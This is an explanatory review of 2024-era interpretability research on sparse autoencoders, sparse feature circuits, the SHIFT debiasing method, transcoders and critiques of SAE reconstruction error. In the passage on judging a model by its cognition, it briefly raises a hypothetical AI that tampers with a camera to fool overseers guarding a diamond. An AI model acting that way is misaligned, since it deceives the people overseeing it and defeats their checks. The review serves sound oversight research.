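# Sparse feature circuits, transcoders and critiques of sparse autoencoders in 2024

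## Sparse autoencoders and the circuits built from them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break a language model's internal activity into many separate parts that a person can hope to name. During 2024, SAEs became one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers began combining the parts into explanations of whole computations, and some of them also began to doubt that the model itself uses these parts as variables.

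A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in its network, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of numbers (512 of them in the small open model Pythia-70M). Interpreting an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to many unrelated things.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. A feature is a variable that the model represents, such as "this noun is plural", and under superposition a model represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active, reading either of the others gives −0.5 instead of 0, and the model can remove that error by setting negative values to zero. This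 works as long as features rarely occur together, but it makes each neuron respond to at least two features.

An SAE tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a learned unit whose encoder weights decide when it fires and whose column of V is the direction it adds. Training minimises

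‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, a sparsity penalty, pushes the SAE to use few latents at once. The loss does not depend on what the model later does with x, so whether latents match features is an open empirical question.

Much of the work appeared alongside the formal papers in posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Nanda (2024) described one batch of Google DeepMind's work, including replications and negative results, as below the team's bar for a paper.

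### From latents to a graph

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation, drawn as nodes and edges, that is meant to explain one behaviour. Earlier circuits used attention heads or neurons as nodes, which researchers could not interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, March 2024) used SAE latents as nodes instead.

Their method starts by throwing nothing away. An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, and Marks and colleagues keep the difference, the reconstruction error ε, as a term of its own:

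x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + c + ε

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the latents' directions. The two sides are equal by construction, so substituting the right-hand side into the model doesn't change its outputs. In Pythia-70M, the errors, whatever they contain, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. The researchers trained SAEs for the token embeddings and for three places in each of the model's six layers: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP layer, which processes each token's vector separately; and the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. That makes 19 SAEs with 32,768 latents each. Each latent and error term at each token position becomes a node in a graph.

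The next step is to find out which nodes matter for a given behaviour. This needs a metric m computed from the model's output. For subject-verb agreement, m can be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is", and the inputs come in pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let a be a node's value on the first input and a′ its value on the second. The node's indirect effect is the change in m when the model runs on the first input but someone forces this one node to take its value from the second:

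IE = m(x with a set to a′) − m(x)

An exact answer costs a separate run of the model for every node, which is hopeless with more than 600,000 latents per token position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. It takes the slope of m at the node's original value and assumes that the slope holds all the way:

IE ≈ ∇m(a) · (a′ − a)

Integrated gradients is slower and more careful. It measures the slope at ten points on the way from a to a′ and uses their average:

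IE ≈ (1/10) [∇m(a + 0.1(a′ − a)) + ∇m(a + 0.2(a′ − a)) + … + ∇m(a′)] · (a′ − a)

A one-number example shows how the extra computation can improve the estimate. Suppose the metric is m(a) = max(0, a − 1) and a moves from 0 to 3. The metric rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. The slope at a = 0 is 0, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0 × 3 = 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope at ten evenly spaced points: 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The slope is 0 at the first three points and 1 at the other seven, so the average is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

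Attribution patching was generally more accurate than this in real networks. Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects. They found that attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients largely corrected those underestimates, and they used it throughout.

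The method then drops every node whose average effect, positive or negative, is smaller in magnitude than a threshold. It filters edges in a similar way. An edge's weight is the product of the change in the upstream node, that node's influence on the downstream node, and the downstream node's influence on m. For edges between the residual streams of adjacent layers, the method also subtracts the effect that passes through the attention and MLP nodes between them, so that no path is counted twice. The remaining nodes and edges form the sparse feature circuit.

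### How much the circuits explain

The main test used four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject, from "The parents…" to "The athlete that the managers like…", where a second noun stands in the way. To score a circuit C, the researchers ablated everything outside it, setting each other node to its average value, and measured how much of the behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

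M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The scores exclude the earliest layers, whose nodes respond to particular words that the test sentences may not contain.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes of a sparse feature circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few of the feature circuit's nodes destroyed the behaviour, whereas destroying it with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

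The comparison favors the SAEs, as Marks and colleagues point out. An error node is a full 512-number vector but counts as a single node, so a circuit that includes one gets everything the SAE missed at that point. When they removed all the error nodes in the residual stream, the circuits' performance fell severely, and no number of latents restored it. Removing the error nodes of attention and MLP layers did less damage. The circuits are therefore small partly because they include nodes that nobody can interpret.

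The neuron side of the comparison is also questionable. "Neuron" there meant any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream, and there is less reason to expect a model's features to line up with those than with the units inside an MLP layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the contrary position in its title. The factor of fifteen or more probably applies to one choice of neurons rather than to neurons in general.

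The researchers examined in detail a circuit small enough to label by hand. Its 86 nodes handle subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and information about the subject's number is moved to the clause's last word, where the model predicts the main verb. Over 85% of the latents also appear in the circuit for agreement across prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars have"), which suggests that the model handles the two constructions with mostly shared mechanisms. But the 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it accounts for about a fifth of the model's behaviour on the task. The rest depends on nodes that the threshold removed.

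Annotators found latents easier to understand than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated random neurons 32.6 for interpretability, random latents 52.8, and latents from the agreement circuit 62.3. The annotators were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so a less expert group might have given different scores.

The researchers also ran the method without choosing behaviours in advance. They clustered the contexts in which Pythia-70M predicts the next token well and computed a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. One cluster, about continuing numbered lists, looked like a single skill. Its circuit had two mechanisms, one using general latents for "the next number" and the other using narrow latents that detect a repeated pattern such as "Step 3" and copy the 3 forward. The researchers had no measure of how good the thousands of circuits were.

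### SHIFT: editing a classifier by hand

The paper's most discussed experiment put latents to practical use in a technique called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). SHIFT is for classifiers that may have learned the wrong thing from their training data, when the mistake can't be detected using that data.

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies. They used only male professors and female nurses for training, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier mostly learned to detect gender. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time.

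Using only the biased data, the researchers identified the 67 latents that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. A person then examined the texts that made each latent fire and the words it made the model more likely to produce. They removed a latent that fired on words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", but kept one that fired on "RN" and "nurse". In all, they judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero, which raised profession accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining the linear classifier on the same biased data, with the 55 latents still off, raised it to 93.1%, compared with 93.0% for an "oracle" trained on balanced data.

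| Method (Pythia-70M) | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random latents ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 latents, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
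| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender would score near 50% on gender accuracy, and "worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and job. The concept bottleneck limits the classifier's input to how close a text is to 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure". The human judge did about as well as a procedure that picked latents using the balanced labels. Neurons gave the judge almost no useful information. One neuron fired at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on tokens with capitals or digits.

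The first step worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, where ablating 43 of 46 latents gave only 76.0% accuracy. Retraining raised accuracy to 95.0%, the same as the oracle.

### Judging a model by its cognition

Samuel Marks, the paper's first author, thought SHIFT mattered well beyond biographies. In April 2024 he argued that overseers usually judge a model by its outputs, and that some bad models produce outputs that look just as good as a good model's. For example, if people check on an AI guarding a diamond through a camera, they may approve equally of a system that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the camera. Marks proposed assuming that nobody can tell the two apart by their behaviour, and asking whether someone could still do it by examining how each arrives at its answers.

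He turned this into a test problem about behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers agree on every input the overseer can use, but only one does the intended task. The overseer must find out which one without any labelled example on which they differ. An easy instance is a profession classifier and a gender classifier compared only on male professors and female nurses.

Marks acknowledged that the experiment was easy. SHIFT needed only a ranked list of latents and did not use the circuit's edges, so the experiment is evidence for latents as units but not for the graphs built from them. It also involved only one suspect classifier, while the stated problem involves two. Marks worried more about labelling the latents. Suppose one classifier sorts statements by whether they are true, and the other by whether smart humans believe them. The second may well contain a latent for "true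 according to humans", but someone still has to distinguish it from a latent for "true", and the two activate together on every statement humans can check. Interpreters understand a latent by the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, which is the kind of behavioural evidence the approach was meant to avoid relying on. The method might therefore replace a hard problem about models with an equally hard one about latents. Marks hoped that a latent's role in circuits would help to identify it. He also thought camera tampering was a better target, because a model that relies on the camera should have latents about cameras.

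Debiasing the Bias in Bios classifier turned out to be even easier than expected. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post of March 2025, reported that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training on the remaining text gave 93.7% accuracy without an SAE. That classifier read an early layer of Pythia-70M; on the layer used for SHIFT, deletion gave 86.5%. Ablating ten latents of the SAE on the token embeddings gave 85.6%, compared with 88.5% from ablating all 55 latents.

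Marks accepted the main point in a reply. He wrote that SHIFT had worked as intended but no longer beat the alternatives. It might have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, he added, in which case it could fail wherever deleting words fails. He thought SHIFT still had one advantage, because a list of latents can reveal a problem that an overseer would otherwise have to notice before deleting words.

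### Google DeepMind's test

The same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published more general evidence against SAEs. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports their search for something useful that SAEs do better than simpler tools.

They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests from the activations of the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT. They compared probes that could use only one or a few SAE latents with a dense linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of refusing) absent from the training data. They expected the SAE probes to do better here because a dense probe can fit accidental patterns in its training data,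 while a few meaningful latents should capture harmful intent and little else.

The dense probe instead generalized better. It scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data, meaning it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. Probes on single latents could not fit the training set. Probes with around 20 latents fitted it and did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but they did less well on the new data, though the remaining gap was generally small with five or more latents. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Dense probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the new data than probes trained on the original activations, compared with 0.002 lower on familiar data. Some of the information that the SAEs fail to reconstruct evidently matters for the task.

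SAEs did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its training data. A latent for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and the team cleaned the data, which also improved the dense probe. This advantage may be slight, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines without SAEs could spot such accidental correlations about as well. The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research lower priority but keep SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

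Marks objected that even a perfect SAE, with a clean latent for every concept, might not yield sparse probes that generalise better to new data. In his view, the experiment had undermined the idea that classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. He thought a fair test would let a person choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents, as in SHIFT. A member of the team answered that the probing result was only one of several reasons, alongside other failed applications and known defects of the latents. They added that a wide gap on a task people care about still counts against SAEs, whether the SAEs are poor or the model doesn't represent "harmful intent" as a single concept.

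Marks's objection seems logically sound, and it leaves SAEs with little positive evidence of their own. He later argued, in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, that solving a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, is good evidence that an insight is real. The biographies task no longer meets that standard. Marks held that the case for SHIFT still holds in principle when no labelled data can separate the intended signal from the unwanted one. One commenter doubted that this would happen in practice if people put as much effort into making the data as into interpretability.

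The two sides had similar views of what SAEs are. Another member of the DeepMind team described them as a way to partly understand activations, more like a clustering algorithm than a method for finding a model's "true representational directions". Marks agreed and said he had treated them that way all along.

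## How transcoders trace computation through a model's layers

An SAE describes the output of an MLP layer, but it doesn't explain how the layer computed that output. Tracing the computation by hand is hard because a typical latent is spread over thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Gradients, as in sparse feature circuits, can estimate how a latent before the layer affects one after it, but the gradient changes with the input. For example, if a latent for Polish surnames makes a later latent fire on one sentence, the gradient on that sentence doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish-surname latent sometimes fires without the later one. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) wanted to find connections that hold across inputs. They first posted their solution in April 2024.

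A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates an MLP layer. It has the same architecture as an SAE, but its input x is the vector that enters the layer and its target is the vector that comes out:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

A transcoder is trained to match a layer's output, whereas the first term of an SAE's loss compares the SAE's output with its input, x. The transcoder can therefore replace the layer, and its latents are steps in a computation that a person can follow.

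Several researchers had already raised the idea of transcoders, but none had explored it in detail. Li and colleagues suggested it in 2023 under the name "MLP stretchers", a team at Anthropic called it "predicting future activations", and Samuel Marks discussed "input-output SAEs".

### Connections that don't depend on the input

Take a latent in a later layer, with encoder vector e, and ask what an earlier transcoder contributes to it. Apart from a constant, the earlier transcoder adds z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … to the residual stream, where d₁, d₂ and so on are its decoder vectors. The later latent reads the stream by taking a dot product with e, so it receives

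e · (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …) = z₁(d₁ · e) + z₂(d₂ · e) + …

The dot products in brackets depend only on the weights. Together they form a vector called the pullback:

p = W_decᵀ e

Multiplying p elementwise by the activations z(x) gives each earlier latent's contribution on input x. For example, let p = (2, 0.5) and z(x) = (0, 4). The first latent has the stronger connection, but it is inactive on this input and contributes 2 × 0 = 0. The second contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is the total.

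The pullback is still a gradient of the later latent's input with respect to the earlier latents' activations. But this gradient is the same for every input to the model, because the transcoder has replaced the MLP's nonlinearities and only linear operations remain between one latent's decoder and the next one's encoder.

The same method works on the model's vocabulary. Multiplying the transposed token-embedding matrix by a latent's encoder vector e gives a "de-embedding", a score for how strongly each token would directly activate the latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European, especially Polish, surnames.

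Pullbacks are only a rough guide to which latents matter on real text, since a strongly connected latent may almost never fire. For each of two later latents, the researchers compared the top ten earlier latents by pullback with the top ten by average contribution on real text. The lists shared six entries for one latent and three for the other. When the lists were extended to fifty, the overlap was 44% and 14%, respectively.

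An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and moves a linear transformation of those tokens' vectors to the current position. The method takes these weights from the model's run and treats them as constants, so it can trace what information a head moved but not why it attended to those tokens. It also treats as constant the factor by which layer normalisation rescales each vector before a layer processes it.

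A greedy search builds the graph by finding the strongest contributors to a latent, then the strongest contributors to each of those, keeping only the most important paths at every step. As in the work of Marks and colleagues, error nodes account for everything the transcoders do not capture.

### How well the first transcoders worked

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, transcoders and SAEs gave almost the same trade-off between sparsity and the model's loss (the average negative log probability it gives to the actual next token). This surprised the researchers, who had expected imitating a computation to be harder than copying a vector. However, loss at a single layer is a weak test here, since replacing the layer's output with its average didn't make the loss much worse either, perhaps because training had left the model with backup circuits.

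Replacing all twelve MLP layers in GPT-2 small with transcoders raised the loss from 3.59 to 4.23, which means the typical probability on the correct token fell by almost half (e^−0.64 ≈ 0.53). Keeping the first and last MLP layers intact reduced the loss only to 4.06. A circuit traced through all the layers therefore belongs to a substantially worse language model than GPT-2 small. The circuit may still explain a particular behaviour of GPT-2 small correctly, but the average loss does not show which circuits do. Even an unchanged loss would not show that a circuit is correct, because two networks can produce the same outputs through different steps.

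The latents were mostly easy to interpret. Of the 30 the researchers inspected at layer 8, 29 showed a pattern, although nine of these fired only on a single token or on forms of a single verb. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable, which is too small a difference to mean much. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat SAEs on sparsity and loss, but the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

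Dunefsky and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, which they called blind case studies. They tried to work out what a latent does from its connections alone, tracing circuits on real prompts that they could not read. In one study, they traced latent 355 at layer 8 on a prompt that strongly activated it. The current token contributed through first-layer latents whose de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. The token before it contributed through a latent for years such as 1973 and 1971, and earlier tokens contributed through latents for surnames and an opening parenthesis. The researchers guessed that latent 355 fired on semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the texts, the strongest examples were semicolons in citations like "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

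The guess was slightly too narrow, because the latent also fired more weakly on semicolons in other parenthetical phrases. In another study, the researchers guessed wrong about a latent that fired on economic statistics. The blinding was also weak, since first-layer latents often correspond to single tokens and so reveal much of the prompt. For six of the studies, the researchers therefore did not allow themselves any information about which first-layer latents were active.

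They also revisited a known circuit, which makes GPT-2 small continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 10 was important to this circuit. The most important transcoder latents there fired on years in a certain range and promoted later years. When fewer than 24 units were used, transcoder latents explained the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent, which promoted all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. The full transcoder did not match the original layer's performance.

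### Udell's replication

David Udell's group later tested whether circuits made of ordinary SAE latents could explain everyday predictions. They replicated the gradient-based algorithm of Marks and colleagues on GPT-2 small and ran it on five prompts, including "Copyright (C" and "Make America Great". For each prompt, they checked which tokens were promoted by the latent with the largest estimated effect on the prediction. Only two of these latents matched the model's top prediction, one for closing parentheses and one for "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", the model predicted "hello", but the top latent was related to code.

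Even in the two successful cases, the edges explained little. The three strongest upstream latents were nearly the same for both prompts. Two had no clear meaning, and one was for casual exclamations. Udell's group concluded that approximations made separately at each point of a model cannot be combined into full explanations, and that circuits probably need approximations that span layers.

This is a lot to conclude from five prompts in one small model. The scoring was also strict. After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top latent promoted surnames of various Michaels, which a more lenient judge might have accepted. The group also didn't test a cross-layer method. They cited Anthropic's success in explaining addition, but that work also used transcoders instead of SAEs and a far more capable model, so the cross-layer design may not be why it succeeded.

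### Skip connections and cross-layer transcoders

By early 2025 there was better evidence for choosing transcoders over SAEs. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained both on the same models and data. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used it to judge whether new texts would activate the latent. On Pythia-160M, with 32 latents active at a time, its judgments were right 70.2% of the time for SAEs and 78.7% for transcoders.

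Plain transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs did, by 1.23% against 1.10%, and by 1.46% against 0.79% with 64 active latents. Paulo and colleagues fixed this by adding a linear shortcut from the transcoder's input to its output. This "skip transcoder" raised the loss by 0.73% with 32 active latents and scored 80.9% on recognition. It also beat SAEs on both measures in Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. However, the shortcut carries part of the computation outside the latents, which makes that part harder to explain, and the researchers left its interpretation to future work.

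Anthropic changed the architecture more radically. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimated output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(k) lists the activations of latents that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. Cross-layer transcoders are meant to produce shorter graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with latents in the first layer, which reduced the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

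The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports about 50%.

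To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer substitute for the model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run and add whatever error term each layer needs. The substitute's outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only because of the error terms. They use this substitute to produce an attribution graph, whose nodes are active latents, input tokens, errors and possible outputs. As with the pullback, an edge's weight is the source latent's activation times a fixed connection strength, but the connection now includes paths through the frozen attention heads. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

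For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku had one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed.

In other cases the graphs are nearly useless. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path that reaches one stops there. When the team gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace the refusal to its source. Frozen attention causes a different failure. Haiku correctly chose option B when a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended. The graph showed information flowing from the "B" in the question to the answer, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*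 (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between latents.

### Does the substitute work the same way?

A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce every MLP output through steps the model doesn't take. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in the original model and compared the effects on later latents with the influences in the attribution graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also perturbed the original model and the single-prompt substitute in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Short paths in an attribution graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

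In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) argued that part of the problem lies in the training objective. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a neuron in the second computes the AND. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Four first-layer latents responded to the four input combinations that make the formula true and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. Removing the second-layer neuron from the original network destroys the answer, so the transcoder's circuit is wrong. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, recovered both steps.

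The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it treats all of a latent's decoder vectors as one long vector. Writing equally strongly to four layers multiplies that vector's length by √4 = 2, while using four separate latents multiplies the penalty by four. If the same incentive operates in language models, cross-layer transcoders should concentrate their active latents in early layers. In GPT-2 small, their first layer had far more active latents than later ones, often over three times as many, whereas ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

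Lange and colleagues also compared the two tools on the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. Ordinary transcoders suggested that general latents for present-tense verbs helped produce the word "sell". Suppressing these latents made the model write "selling", and they had similar effects in an invented licence. The cross-layer graph contained no such latents and suggested pure memorisation. The steering results favour the first account, but the true circuit is unknown, and the researchers allowed that the cross-layer version might be right here. Their preferred remedy, which they had not tried, was to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

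Later work has also questioned ordinary transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 of them, on models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and found that many latents were near-copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies often accounted for about half or more of all latent activity. The paper also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which are tables of slopes showing how each output responds to a small change in each input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron copies alone scored the same, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. The other latents also tended to differ between training runs that started from different random weights. When a transcoder with a million latents was trained a second time, only about 22,000 of them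 reappeared. This is close to the 20,480 units that the layer's own neurons provide if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

These results support the argument for neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and weaken part of the original motivation for transcoders, but they don't make transcoders redundant. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units specific to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. It is less clear whether the model uses such a latent as a variable. The Jacobian test covers only small changes, so it could miss a latent whose role appears only under larger interventions.

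In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers whose weights are mostly zero and pruned them to small, readable circuits for narrow tasks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* later reproduced the main results but found evidence that these circuits also differ from the model's true computations.

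## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Circuits built from SAE latents or transcoder latents match the original model only when error terms are included, so their value depends partly on how much of the model's computation is left in those terms. In early 2024, researchers often measured this with a score called loss recovered. They replaced an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and compared the resulting loss with the original model's loss and the loss after setting the activation to zero.

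loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

A discussion on the Alignment Forum showed how this makes SAEs look better than they are. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE inserted has a loss of 3, and the model with the activation set to zero has a loss of 13. The score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. But one extra unit of loss means the typical probability on the correct token has fallen by 63% (e^−1 ≈ 0.37). The score is high only because setting the whole residual stream to zero halfway through a model raises the loss so much that the denominator becomes very large.

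The commenter who started the discussion preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one with the SAE inserted. By that estimate, a single SAE usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result the commenter knew of was a tenth, for OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. Others agreed that loss recovered was misleading but pointed out that the right scaling curve is hard to find for most models, so these figures are rough.

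A similar exchange followed *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), in which Joseph Bloom released a set of SAEs that many researchers went on to use. Bloom called the reconstruction scores "pretty good" because inserting an SAE raised the loss from about 3.3 to no more than 3.6. A commenter replied that 0.3 is roughly the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, a model seven times as large, and that inserting just one SAE could do this much damage. The comparison is inexact because GPT-2 and Pythia use different tokens and their losses were measured on different text. Bloom nevertheless agreed that the scores were good only compared with earlier ones.

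Whether the lost performance matters depends on what the SAEs are for. Another participant argued that explaining a narrow task or monitoring a model doesn't require a substitute that predicts all text well. The critic answered that success on a narrow task is too easy. In the extreme case of a single token, the activation is one fixed vector, so a researcher can call that vector a feature, reconstruct it perfectly and learn nothing. A model of limited size presumably reuses general algorithms across tasks, so explanations that work only one task at a time probably miss them. The other participant thought that large models might instead be collections of a great many crude heuristics, and doubted that either of them could prove the point. The critic's argument is strong against treating latents as the model's own variables, but weaker against using them as a rough tool.

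### Are the errors worse than noise?

Loss recovered measures how much an SAE's errors hurt the model's predictions, but not whether other errors of the same size would hurt them as much. In March 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small. He replaced each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, and compared how much the model's predictions changed. If an SAE misses only unimportant detail, its reconstruction should change the predictions no more than the random point does.

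Gurnee measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the altered model gives them q₁, q₂ and so on, then

KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

This measure is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. It can reveal changes that don't affect the loss, since a model may keep the same probability on the correct token while changing the probabilities of all the others.

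Over 2 million tokens, Bloom's SAEs for the residual stream produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. The reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original vectors, but correcting for this did not eliminate the difference. A build-up of correlated errors over many tokens did not explain it either, because the ratio stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token. When he compared one reconstruction at a time with 500 random points, many reconstructions changed the model's output about as much as the random points did, and many others changed it far more. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the distance between an activation and its reconstruction might not make the reconstruction more faithful.

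The weak point of Gurnee's test was its random baseline, isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that isotropic noise affected GPT-2 far less than noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They did not rerun Gurnee's test, but their result suggested that almost any realistic error would look worse than isotropic noise.

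Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, did rerun it. They first found a flaw in the earlier baseline of Heimersheim and Mendel, who had moved each activation towards another one. That direction includes the negative of the original activation, so part of the effect comes from erasing what was already there. Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two unrelated activations instead. If activations are sums of features, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … plus a constant, the constant cancels, and the difference is

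x₁ − x₂ = (f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)) d₁ + (f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)) d₂ + …

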